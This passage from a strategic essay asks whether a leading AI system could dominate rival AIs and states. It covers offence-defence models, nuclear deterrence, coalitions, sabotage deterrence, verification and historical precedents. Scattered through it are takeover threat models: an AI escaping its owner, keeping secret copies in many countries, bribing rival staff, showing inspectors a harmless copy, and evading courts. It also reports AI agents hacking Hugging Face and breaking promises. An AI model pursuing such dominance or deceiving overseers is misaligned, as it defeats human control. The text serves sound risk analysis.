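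In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) later applied the bargaining approach to conflict between AI and people, arguing that failures of information and commitment are especially likely there. He mentions that AI capabilities are hard to measure, that AI systems are hard to interpret, and that AIs and people analyse information differently. The first two problems would also arise between AI systems. The third might be smaller, particularly if both systems had learned from similar data.

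### Whether attackers have the advantage

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make what they call a provisional case that defence time and lag are both fairly likely to be longer than attack time. They argue briefly that having more developers should shorten the lag between them, while large, unpredictable jumps in ability should lengthen it. For defence time, they rely on research about computer security, where they expect AI systems to compete.

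Much of this argument comes from Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, who ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In one of their models, the defender's software has a fixed number of flaws, and both sides search for them at random. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker benefits only from flaws that it has found and the defender has not. If there are 100 flaws, the attacker can expect to be left with these:

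| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws, equal effort | Usable flaws, attacker makes ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

At first, more effort on both sides helps the attacker, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Later it helps the defender, who has found nearly all of them. The last column shows the results for an attacker with far more resources than the defender. Ten times the effort gets the attacker 90 usable flaws instead of nine when the defender has found only ten, but just one more when the defender has found 90.

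Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. Suppose a front has ten points, each with room for 100 of the attacker's vehicles, and the attacker uses up two vehicles to beat each defending one. If both sides have 200 vehicles, the defender puts 20 at each point. The attacker sends 100 to each of two points, uses up 40 at each, and gets 120 through. If both sides have 500, the defender has 50 at each point and nothing gets through. A larger attacking army wouldn't help, because each point still has room for only 100 of its vehicles. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the Normandy landings of 1944 as a historical example. The Allies used deception to make the German army spread its forces thinly, and were already so crowded on one beach that more troops might not have helped them there.

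The advantage of attackers in these models is greatest when investment is low, and AI systems competing for dominance would presumably invest a great deal in defence, which weakens the case for the attacker. But the software model assumes that no new flaws appear. A system that rewrites its own code every week keeps adding them, so its defender might never get close to finding them all. A single remaining flaw could be enough for an attacker, though the damage a flaw allows varies greatly. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect of automated searches for flaws ambiguous. If both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, which is plausible for highly optimised tools, the defender benefits.

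Speed matters as well as the amount of effort. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models an intruder who must get past a series of defences before being detected. The chance of at least one successful break-in is very sensitive to the relative speed of the two sides. For example, if an intruder has a 10 per cent chance of getting past each of three defences undetected, an attempt succeeds one time in 1,000, and at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds about 63 per cent of the time. If faster attacks raise the chance at each defence to 20 per cent, at least one of the 1,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed.

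AI may speed up attacks less than in this example. Computers already carry out many steps automatically, and others have to wait for a person to make a mistake. Attackers also often work slowly to avoid notice. Defenders can slow an intruder down by limiting transfers, locking accounts or requiring human approval for risky actions. An AI system that used these measures against a rival would also slow its own work, which might matter in a close race. According to the paper, it is therefore hard to predict how AI will change the relative speeds of attack and defense.

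The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI probably helped defenders find many of the record number of serious software flaws disclosed in June. That looks like the later part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, but the number is hard to interpret without knowing how many flaws remain and how quickly people fixed the known ones. The AI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July took days instead of months, which is some evidence that attacks can be quick. But the attack only gave the agents access to the company's systems, and the company survived. In the lag-attack-defence model, an attack has to disable the rival permanently, which is much harder than breaking in.

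To defeat a rival permanently, a stronger AI system might have to reach every copy of the rival's weights. A rival with even one offline backup could start again if someone gave it computers. The stronger system would then also have to control the supply of computers, so software alone would not be enough.

A moderate advantage for attackers could be worse for everyone than a large one. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is much easier than attack, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. When attack is much easier, war is likely, but it tends to be quick and small. Between these extremes, the states need heavy arms to deter each other, and any wars are large. If the same holds for AI systems, lasting competition could consume a large share of their resources even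 if none of them won.

### Nuclear retaliation

States with nuclear weapons can retaliate against the leader in AI even if their own AI systems can't beat it. Several of the arguments about decisive strategic advantage therefore depend on whether superintelligent AI could prevent a nuclear state from retaliating. Rendall and colleagues describe the main worries, which are that AI might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or make a missile defence that stops every missile.

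According to an essay published by the Modern War Institute, superintelligence might give the first country to build it a "wonder weapon" that could overwhelm any enemy system. The essay quotes a comparison with the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. Nobody knows what a far more intelligent system could invent, so such a weapon can't be ruled out, but it is also hard to predict how soon it might exist or whether rivals would notice it being built.

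In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon argues that AI with general human abilities will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks countermeasures could defeat attempts to end it, and that even superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. For instance, a state that feared for its submarines could build more of them or add decoys.

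The best evidence that a stronger AI system couldn't defeat its rivals this quickly comes from physical limits. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy explained that submarines are hard to find because the search area covers tens of millions of square miles and seawater blocks almost all electromagnetic radiation. Radar works well against ships and aircraft but much less well under water, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, which may stay submerged for months. A more intelligent searcher could make better use of faint sounds, but seawater would still limit its radar.

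An attacker also has to succeed almost completely. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. There is still a 40 per cent chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. If the attacker's chance against each submarine rises to 99 per cent, there is still about a 10 per cent chance that at least one survives. The chance of any surviving would be lower if one discovery exposed the whole fleet.

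IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even an early superintelligence would find it very difficult to neutralise an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy noticed and intervened. The systems that control these weapons can run without an outside network connection, which protects them from attacks over the internet. The paper predicts that a takeoff lasting months or years would give China time to notice and respond to an American lead. A sudden jump in ability could catch a rival unprepared, but the paper argues that such a jump would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

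Strong deterrence does not guarantee peace. Rendall and colleagues warn that governments might be quick to use their weapons in a crisis if they feared a disabling first strike, even without good reason. By appearing close to a breakthrough, the side that is ahead could therefore provoke a war it hoped to prevent.

Nuclear weapons protect a rival AI system only if a state would use them on its behalf. Few governments would start a nuclear war because a foreign system had deleted a company's models. An AI system might therefore be able to disable its rivals without disabling any nuclear arsenal. It would have to avoid appearing to threaten any government's survival, and governments could still respond with sanctions, arrests or attacks on its data centres.

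Deterrence could also affect an AI system differently from a country. The system might not care about the people who would die, but it would still lose power stations, chip factories and the workers it relied on, unless it had become self-sufficient. If its copies ran secretly in many countries, including the one it had attacked, a government might not know where to aim. A system whose data centres were all in one country would be much easier to threaten.

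## Can rivals and governments combine against the leader?

A leader that can beat each of its rivals separately may still lose to all of them together. Suppose three AI systems, A, B and C, hold 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the world's computing power and machines. Under the simplest contest formula (m = 1), A has a 53 per cent chance of beating B alone and a 62 per cent chance of beating C alone, but only a 40 per cent chance against both at once. If fighting is more decisive (m = 3), these chances become 60, 80 and 23 per cent. Lanchester's law also favours rivals that fight together.

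Any two of these systems outweigh the third, so C can decide the outcome although it is the smallest. Suppose the winners divide a defeated system's resources in proportion to their own. If C helps B defeat A, C ends up with 42 per cent of the total and B with 58; if it helps A defeat B, C ends up with 38 per cent and A with 62. C gains resources either way, but is then alone with a stronger system. It is safer if A and B both survive, so it has reason to defend whichever is attacked, and to stop before the attacker is destroyed. If A expects this, it has little reason to attack, so a balance of power can last even if every system would rather dominate.

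The coalition has to act while it is still stronger than A. If A's resources grow by 40 per cent a year and those of B and C grow by 10 per cent, A will have more than B and C combined in about 20 months.

### How often coalitions have worked

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that no state could dominate the others for long. When one state grows too strong, he argued, the others build up their own power, partly by copying its methods (internal balancing), and form alliances against it (external balancing). His evidence came from Europe and the global system that grew out of it, but he thought the rule held in every century.

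*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) tested this theory on a much wider range of cases. A companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), has eight case studies from before or outside modern Europe, including Assyria, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, and ancient India and China. In case after case, one state came to dominate. According to Oxford University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations* (2019), the book also surveys more than 40 state systems over 7,500 years and finds balanced and unbalanced outcomes about equally common. Europe was exceptional in never having a single dominant power.

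This does not mean that a coalition of AI systems has an even chance of stopping a leader. Some systems of states may have stayed balanced because armies could not travel far, not because alliances stopped anyone. Kaufman and colleagues also set a fairly low standard for dominance. They count a system as mainly hierarchical if one state has political and military control over most of it, so Rome qualifies even though it had the Parthian Empire as a neighbour. The survey is good evidence that coalitions often fail to stop one state from controlling most of a system, but weaker evidence that a leader could remove every rival.

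China is the clearest case of coalitions failing to stop a leader. Several kingdoms fought one another for centuries, and coalitions held back first Wei and then Qi when each became too strong. But coalitions failed against Qin, which conquered all the other kingdoms by 221 BC. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, Hui warns against treating Europe as the norm and China as an exception. Hui sees international competition as a contest of strategies, in which a state seeking domination can work to defeat the coalition against it.

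Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books on balance-of-power theory and found strong evidence against the idea that balance is the normal condition of international politics, though a weaker version of the theory might survive.

Whether states combine against a leader also depends on the type of leader. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined alliances over the last five centuries. European states often combined against a power that threatened to dominate the continent, but much less often against the leading sea power. As power at sea became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, and more states allied with the leader than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory.

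An AI system that sold useful services could resemble a sea power, because its customers would have reason to support it and might not object as it grew. Seizing data centres would be more like sending an army across a border. A leader that outgrows its rivals through trade may therefore face less resistance than one that attacks them, even if both would end up equally dominant.

### Why coalitions fail

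A coalition first has to agree on who the threat is. Kaufman and colleagues point out that several states may be trying to dominate at once, so an alliance against one can help another succeed. States may also side with a strong but distant power against a weaker neighbour, and later find that they have helped the more dangerous of the two. AI developers would have similar trouble. When two leaders are as close as OpenAI and Anthropic were in mid-2026, a coalition that held one back would put the other in the lead.

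Even when all the rivals see the threat, each would prefer to leave the others to stop the leader. Suppose ten rivals would each gain 30 units of resources if the leader were stopped, and stopping it takes 100 units. If they share the burden equally, each contributes 10 and comes out 20 ahead. But a rival that expects the other nine to manage without it can contribute nothing and still gain the 30. Political scientists call this buck-passing. Coalitions that need every member are also fragile. If each of the ten is 95 per cent likely to keep its word, independently of the others, there is about a 60 per cent chance that all of them will.

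The leader can make this worse by offering side deals. In the example with three systems, A only has to persuade C to stay out. It might offer C cheap computing power, or a share of B's data centres. C should worry that A will turn on it next, but if C thinks B will lose anyway, it may prefer good terms now to sharing B's defeat. Kaufman and colleagues describe conquerors who used such offers to split alliances, and who weakened individual states by bribing officials or setting factions against each other. An AI system might similarly try to win over staff at a rival company, or some copies of that company's AI system.

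Internal balancing can also be slow, because reforms that strengthen a state usually require powerful people inside it to give something up. A company that is falling behind might have to abandon a profitable product or merge two rival departments. An AI system whose copies are united would have fewer such conflicts, but its owner might still have them.

A coalition's chances also depend on how easily a conqueror can use what it takes. Some ancient empires grew stronger with each conquest, while others spent more on holding new territory than they got from it. Kaufman and colleagues expect balances of power to break down more easily when conquest adds to strength. This would make it harder for a coalition of AI systems to hold off a leader. A conquered province may rebel for generations, but an AI system could run copies of itself on captured chips as soon as it controlled them.

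Some conditions favour the leader's rivals. New powers at the edge of the European system, notably Russia and the United States, repeatedly helped to restore its balance of power. New AI developers might do the same if they can afford the training costs. AI systems could also exchange plans in seconds, whereas ancient kings had to send messengers. Some scholars think the European balance lasted partly because Europeans believed in it, and AI systems trained on human writing would at least know the idea of a balance of power.

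### The case for lasting competition

The argument that AI systems will keep competing rests partly on coalitions against the leader and partly on the claim that no system is likely to get far enough ahead to make a coalition useless.

One reason rivals might catch up with the leader is that the returns to effort seem to diminish. Language models have needed ever larger increases in computing power for the same reduction in their errors. If self-improvement works the same way, each round will add less than the one before. But a system that levelled off far above its rivals could still dominate, so diminishing returns help competition only if the rivals reach a similar level in time.

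The length of each round also matters, because a fixed lead in time is worth more when progress is faster. If each round requires months to train a new model, a leader that is six months ahead can complete only a round or two before its follower reaches the same starting point. This suggests a close race would stay close. The conclusion would change if a system learned to improve itself while running, without training a new model.

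Multiplayer strategy games offer an analogy for what might happen next. In games such as *Civilization*, more land brings more cities, soldiers and research, which help a player take more land. A skilled player who gets ahead of computer-run opponents usually keeps growing until nobody can stop them. But human opponents can foresee this and join forces against the leader. Players often end up in two large alliances of similar strength.

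The analogy probably makes coalitions look too easy. Players see much of the board, can easily talk to each other and mostly care about winning. A company that owns an AI system may care more about next year's revenue than about which system dominates in ten years. The game also has a fixed number of players, and they cannot merge.

### Merger by agreement

Rival AI systems might be able to combine against the leader. Systems that could make unbreakable agreements might act like a single agent with a mixture of their goals. For example, A, B and C could jointly build a successor that gives their goals weights of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, and hand over all their hardware to it.

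Each system might prefer the merger to war. Suppose a war destroyed a fifth of all resources, the winner took the rest, and each system's chance of winning equalled its share of resources before the war. On average, A would end up with 32, B with 28 and C with 20. The merger would give each a quarter more than that.

But two of the systems might do better by leaving out the third. In a three-way merger, B and C would have a combined weight of 60. If they merged with each other first and were sure to defeat A, they could divide everything that survived the fight. This would be worthwhile unless the fight destroyed at least 40 per cent of all resources. A would have the same reason to make C a better offer, and B would then have reason to outbid A. These offers could go on indefinitely unless agreements were binding, in which case the first two systems to reach one might determine the outcome.

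Binding agreements therefore help a coalition but also threaten competition. They prevent side deals, but a coalition that nobody can leave and that controls most of the world's resources is close to a single dominant power, and the original leader might be among those it dominates.

Such a merger faces serious obstacles. Each system would have to verify the others' actual goals, and a system might present a harmless copy for inspection while keeping another elsewhere. The systems' owners would also have to allow the transfer of hardware or be unable to prevent it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated across two different models, but some tried to back out of promises within days, which suggests that they could not bind themselves to agreements.

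### What people can withhold

People could join a coalition against the leading AI system without having any AI of comparable strength, because they control things it needs.

| What people withhold | How soon it hurts | How the system might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Slowly, as old ones fail and rivals buy new ones | Smuggling, or factories of its own |
| Electricity | Within hours or days, when backup supplies run out | Its own power stations |
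| Sites | When it needs to expand | Moving to a country that offers land |
| Licences | As soon as operators obey | Operating illegally or somewhere more permissive |
| Legal ownership | When banks and courts act | Front companies or human partners |

A chip embargo works mainly by letting rivals overtake the system it targets. If a tenth of that system's chips failed each year and it could not replace them, it would still have 59 per cent of them after five years. A rival that started at the same size and added 50 per cent a year would by then have almost 13 times as many chips as the embargoed system. An embargo is therefore useful against a system that has to keep growing to win, but does little against one that could win with the chips it already has.

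Few companies can make the chips that run the most advanced models, so only a small number of suppliers and governments would have to agree to act against the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes tracking where these chips are and adding location features to their built-in software. This would make smuggled chips easier to find, but someone would still have to seize them or switch them off.

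Ownership gives people another advantage. The law treats AI systems as property, so people or companies own the machines, hold the bank accounts and sign the contracts. If a system starts to act against its owner, the owner can ask a court to freeze an account or the police to enter a building, without having to outthink the system. But the owner has to notice the problem and want to stop it. An owner who earns billions from the system, or who hopes to rule with its help, may protect it instead.

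The people who control these resources are tempted to break ranks, like the members of any coalition. If one country cuts off a system's electricity, another may host it to gain investment and tax revenue. A chipmaker that refuses to sell loses the sale, while everyone else shares the benefit of its refusal. Withholding works best when the system cannot easily replace the supplier and the supplier can act alone.

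### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments could also attack a rival's AI project before it was finished. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear states avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return.

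Suppose that one state tries to build an AI that would let it dominate all the others. If it succeeds and controls the AI, its rivals are at its mercy. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop the project in both cases. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect them to start with spying and then move to more open attacks as necessary:

1. Insiders or hackers secretly damage training data, model weights or the training process.
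2. Open cyberattacks disable cooling systems or nearby power plants.
3. Missiles or other physical weapons hit data centres.
4. States threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A state that expects this should not try for dominance. It would also find its project hard to protect. The paper estimates that building data centres deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers could still get in. Deterrence in this account doesn't require a treaty, only that states understand each other's position.

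However, deterrence requires rivals to recognise a bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list defining thresholds and watching rival projects among the hardest problems in their plan. A company training its next commercial model uses much the same chips and methods as a government seeking superintelligence. Suppose one project in 100 is a real bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies flag 90 per cent of such bids but also 5 per cent of ordinary projects. About five in six warnings would then be false. If governments waited for better evidence, they might act too late.

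Projects may also be hard to find or disable. Satellites can easily spot a huge, isolated compound, but they are less helpful if a developer spreads the work across many ordinary data centres that also serve the public. Attackers would then have to damage services that hospitals and businesses use, perhaps in several countries. If AI training comes to need less computing power, hiding it will become easier. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that inspections could help in that case, but a state hiding a project would presumably keep inspectors away from the site.

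Successful sabotage may only delay the leader. If the leader was six months ahead and an attack set it back a year, its closest follower would take the lead and become the next target. That might produce the stalemate hoped for in the paper, as long as someone was able and willing to attack each new leader. There would be no stalemate if one state was much better than the rest at defending its own project and damaging others.

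The danger of escalation is harder to dismiss. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a state facing permanent inferiority might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Non-nuclear options could make war more likely, because the attacker might expect, perhaps wrongly, a milder response.

Secret sabotage carries a different risk. Training runs sometimes fail for no obvious reason, which helps saboteurs hide their work but also means that a government could mistake an ordinary software fault for an attack and retaliate. Sabotage that goes unnoticed may slow the victim down but cannot deter it. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states explain in advance what they would do and when, and that they build data centres far from cities. These measures would reduce the danger, though a state that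 depends on secret access to a rival's computers will not want to say too much about that access.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a plan for dealing with states, but parts of it could also work against an AI system acting on its own goals. If an American system escaped its owner's control, China would have reason to disable it, and the American government might help. Disabling it would be much harder if copies were already running in many countries.

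### Agreements that states could check

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that states can avoid this danger by agreeing not to race. It calls the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that nobody race but will race if it expects the others to.

Suppose each of two states values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. In this trust dilemma, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If racing alone were worth 5, racing would be better whatever the other state did, and the two would be in a prisoner's dilemma, which trust alone would not solve. *The Manhattan Trap* puts racing alone below mutual restraint because the winner of a race could still provoke a war, lose control of its AI or see a small group take power at home. A government that thought these risks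 were small would not be in a trust dilemma.

Governments also need a way to check each other's behaviour. *The Manhattan Trap* is optimistic about this because it predicts that a superintelligence project will be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and to separate from the rest of the economy. States have verified agreements more successfully under such conditions. But *Superintelligence Strategy* says that powerful companies are already financing several superintelligence projects, and these companies also sell AI to the public. If one of them builds the first superintelligent system, it may be difficult to separate that system from the civilian economy.

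*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using AI systems as inspectors. An AI could examine code inside a data centre and report only whether the operator was keeping to the agreement, without revealing commercial or military secrets. Human inspectors would find it harder to forget those secrets. The states would still have to agree on an inspector that neither could manipulate, which might be difficult if the system under inspection was more capable than the inspector.

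### Which checks bind the leader

Governments can punish companies that violate export controls on advanced chips, but the controls only restrict sales to foreign buyers. If the leading AI system is in the country that imposes them, the controls slow its foreign followers and may increase its lead. RAND's simulations of denial policies looked at the opposite case, in which the follower could restrict the leader. A group of countries might be able to restrict the leader if it controlled a step in chip production that the leader could not replace.

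A promise to stop when AI becomes dangerous is much weaker. *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary halt between states, arguing that armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify that the others had stopped. Companies have similar incentives, and a developer that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses. The two leading developers were about a week apart in mid-2026, so either could expect to lose its position by pausing alone for a month. The pause would reduce the risk from that developer's system, but the closest rival's system would take its place unless that rival paused too.

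Competition law has more force, because an authority with the necessary powers can block a merger or order a company to change how it sells its products. But an investigation alone restricts nothing, and an order may come long after the market has changed. Both limits would apply to any inquiry into how Nvidia allocates its chips. Competition law also deals only with companies. If two AI systems with different owners agreed to pursue the same goals, no shares would change hands, and the authorities might have no merger to review.

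## How often have leads in technology and resources become dominance in the past?

Courts and coalitions have brought down some powerful leaders and failed to stop others. Nobody has listed every large lead in technology or resources and how it ended, so nobody can calculate how often such leads become dominance. Kaufman and colleagues' survey of state systems is the closest thing to such a list, but it does not include a count of the leaders that tried to dominate and failed.

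Individual cases are a better guide to how a lead turns into control. Spanish adventurers conquered two American empires, starting with a few hundred men. Britain had the first industrial economy, the United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, and Standard Oil once refined about 90 per cent of America's oil. The important questions in each case are how large the lead was, what it consisted of, whether it gave the leader control over its rivals, and what ended or limited it.

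### The Spanish conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 of them lived in its capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him for a time. In 1520 he had to fight his way out of the city with heavy losses, but he returned the next year and conquered it.

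In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo uses this conquest and two others as precedents for AI takeover. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor in an ambush, and ruled through him and later through puppets. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, but by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes from enemies with more cannons. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with only moderately better technology, and that a small AI might do the same in mildly favourable circumstances.

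Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain these victories. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, Kokotajlo does not think they would have taken over Mexico. He guesses that the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy, because Spain and Portugal had practised conquest elsewhere and their victims had never faced anything like it. The guess is hard to check. In the student article *The Aztec Empire*, Gardiner points out that Spanish accounts presented the conquest as a just war and the local people as childlike, so they are poor evidence of who was more cunning.

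Historians give local allies much of the credit for the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. For the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The Aztecs were the leading power in the region, and weaker peoples who resented their rule combined against them, as balance-of-power theory predicts. The Spanish then broke their treaties and ruled their allies too. An AI system with few resources could similarly gain control by helping others bring down the current leader.

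Disease also mattered, though people disagree about how much. Smallpox spread through Mexico before the final assault, and Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo replies that Cortés had already captured the emperor before smallpox arrived, that it killed his allies as well as his enemies, and that Afonso succeeded without an epidemic. These are good points about how the conquests began, but Afonso took only ports and gained the least control of the three. Kokotajlo accepts that disease later left too few native people to compete with European settlers.

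The conquests don't fit well with the claim that resources lead to dominance, because the winners started with far fewer resources than the losers. Cortés gained power by getting other people to use their resources for him.

### Britain's industrial lead

Britain's lead in production grew over generations. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, a page from a history textbook, puts Britain's share of world manufacturing at 1.9 per cent in 1750, 19.9 per cent in 1860 and 22.9 per cent in 1880. By 1900 it had slipped to 18.5 per cent, behind the United States at 23.6. Modern History Sourcebook's *Tables Illustrating the Spread of Industrialization* shows Britain's share falling from 31.8 per cent in 1870 to 14.0 in 1913, while the United States' rose from 23.3 to 35.8. The two sources differ on the size of Britain's lead, but in both the United States had overtaken Britain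 by the early twentieth century.

Britain's share of the whole world economy was much smaller, at about 3 per cent in 1700, 5 per cent in 1820 and 9 per cent in 1870. The eightfold rise that Forethought uses as a precedent for the United States therefore has to start in about 1500, long before steam power. From 1700 the rise was about threefold. If American output tripled relative to everyone else's, the United States would go from 25 to 50 per cent of the world economy, which is only just the share it would need to start outgrowing the rest.

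Britain's industrial lead let it coerce China but did not last against the United States. In 1750 China manufactured about 17 times as much as Britain, but by 1900 Britain manufactured three times as much as China. The British navy forced China to open its ports and give up Hong Kong, though Britain never governed the country. Britain manufactured almost three times as much as the United States in 1860, but by 1900 the United States manufactured over a quarter more than Britain. The most likely reason for the difference is that Americans copied British industry quickly and China did not.

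Britain tried to prevent copying by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. But Samuel Slater, who had learned to run cotton-spinning machines as an apprentice in Derbyshire, memorized their design and left for America in 1789. There he helped to build the country's first successful water-powered spinning mill.

British rule in India, which looks like the clearest case of an industrial power ruling a weaker rival, began before Britain had an industrial lead. The East India Company won control of Bengal from 1757, when India manufactured far more than Britain, using an army made up largely of Indian soldiers. Britain's later industrial lead may have helped it keep India, but cannot explain how it first took power there.

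Followers also had plenty of time to catch up. British income per person grew by only 0.48 per cent a year between 1700 and 1870, according to Broadberry's *British Economic Growth and Development*, and at that rate it takes about 145 years to double. Broadberry thinks Britain moved ahead mainly because its economy seldom shrank. Suppose two economies of equal size grow by 2 per cent in good years, but one of them shrinks by 10 per cent once a decade. After 50 years, the steadier economy will be almost twice as large as the other. An AI system that rarely suffered setbacks could gain on its rivals in the same way, even if it never grew faster than they do in a good year.

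### The American nuclear monopoly

After the Second World War, the United States probably had a better chance than any other modern country of turning its lead into world rule, but it did not do so. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, dropped two on Japan in August, and was the only country with the most powerful weapon yet made until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. It also had the largest economy, with about 27 per cent of world output in 1950, almost three times the Soviet share.

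The United States' early lead in atomic weapons was less useful than it sounds. It had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine a year later and 13 at the end of 1947. Bombers would have had to carry them deep into Soviet territory, and the Soviet army could have invaded Western Europe in response. In May 1949, a committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender. The country had kept fighting in the war against Germany, in which more than 20 million of its people died.

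The monopoly did not give the United States much control over its rival either. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs under the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work everywhere under an international authority. The plan would have been a step towards a singleton by agreement, at least for nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and the United States responded by flying in food and coal.

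It is hard to separate what American leaders could not do with their nuclear monopoly from what they did not want to do, and an AI system might have fewer scruples about using such an advantage. But the United States had only 13 atomic bombs in 1947 because its factories could not produce the material fast enough, not because of scruples or because it didn't know how to make more. By the time it had about 300, at the end of 1950, the Soviet Union had a handful of its own. An AI developer could face the same problem if it invented something decisive but needed years to build enough of it.

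Spies helped to shorten the American nuclear monopoly. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the American project, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. American intelligence agencies had thought the most probable date for it was mid-1953, so they overestimated the American lead by almost four years, and a leader that makes this mistake may see no need to hurry.

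### Standard Oil

Companies can buy their rivals, which states can rarely do. John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870, when it had at most about a tenth of American refining capacity. Within about ten years it had around 90 per cent.

Standard Oil's size helped it grow. Railways wanted large, regular shipments and gave Standard secret discounts to get them. If a refiner earns 50 cents on each barrel and pays $2 to transport it, a 10 per cent discount on transport raises its profit by 40 per cent. Standard could use such an advantage to undercut smaller refiners, then offer to buy them. In early 1872 it bought 22 of its 26 competitors in Cleveland within a few weeks. It later acquired pipelines that the remaining refiners needed.

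However, Standard could not buy every new source of oil. Drillers struck a huge field at Spindletop in Texas in 1901, and the companies that became Gulf and Texaco built their businesses on Texas oil. Abroad, Russia briefly produced more crude oil than the United States around 1900. By 1911 Standard's share of American refining had fallen to about 64 per cent. Competition had cut that share by more than a quarter in 30 years, but Standard was still far larger than any competitor.

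Legal action took almost two decades to finish breaking Standard Oil's monopoly. Ohio's supreme court ruled against Standard in 1892, and the company reorganised under New Jersey's more permissive laws. The federal government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered the company to split into 34 parts. Standard had controlled most of its rivals, but it still had to obey the courts. An AI company with a similar monopoly would have to obey them too, whereas an AI system acting on its own goals might try to avoid doing so.

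### The cases compared

| Leader | Size of the lead | What it consisted of | Control over rivals | What ended or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain in Mexico, from 1519 | About 500 men against an empire of millions | Steel, horses, guns, experience and local allies | Complete in the Aztec heartland | Independence in 1821 |
| Spain in Peru, from 1532 | 168 men at first | The same, plus an Inca civil war | Complete after about 40 years | Rebellions, then independence in the 1820s |
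| Portugal in the Indian Ocean, by 1513 | Small | Ships, armour, cannons and local allies | Strategic ports only | Too few soldiers, and later Dutch competition |
| Britain, 1750–1900 | About a fifth to a third of world manufacturing at its peak | Machines and the skills to use them | Over India and some of China's trade, but not the United States or Germany | Copying |
| United States, 1945–1949 | The only atomic bombs | Knowledge, factories and bombers | None over the Soviet Union | Few bombs, the Soviet army and spies |
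| Standard Oil, 1870–1911 | About 90 per cent of American refining | Scale, cheap transport and pipelines | It bought most of them | New oilfields and the Supreme Court |

The leaders that gained the most control did so by acquiring what others already had, such as Tlaxcalan warriors, Indian soldiers and Cleveland refineries, rather than by outgrowing everyone else. The leader with the most impressive invention, the atomic bomb, gained the least control over its main rival. Six cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that an AI system's ability to recruit, buy or capture others' resources may matter more than the resources it starts with.

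### How quickly technologies spread

Copying ended Britain's industrial lead and helped to end the American nuclear monopoly. Economists have measured how long copying usually takes. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over the last two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended this work to 31 technologies, including recent ones in computing and renewable energy, and found an average lag of 41 years.

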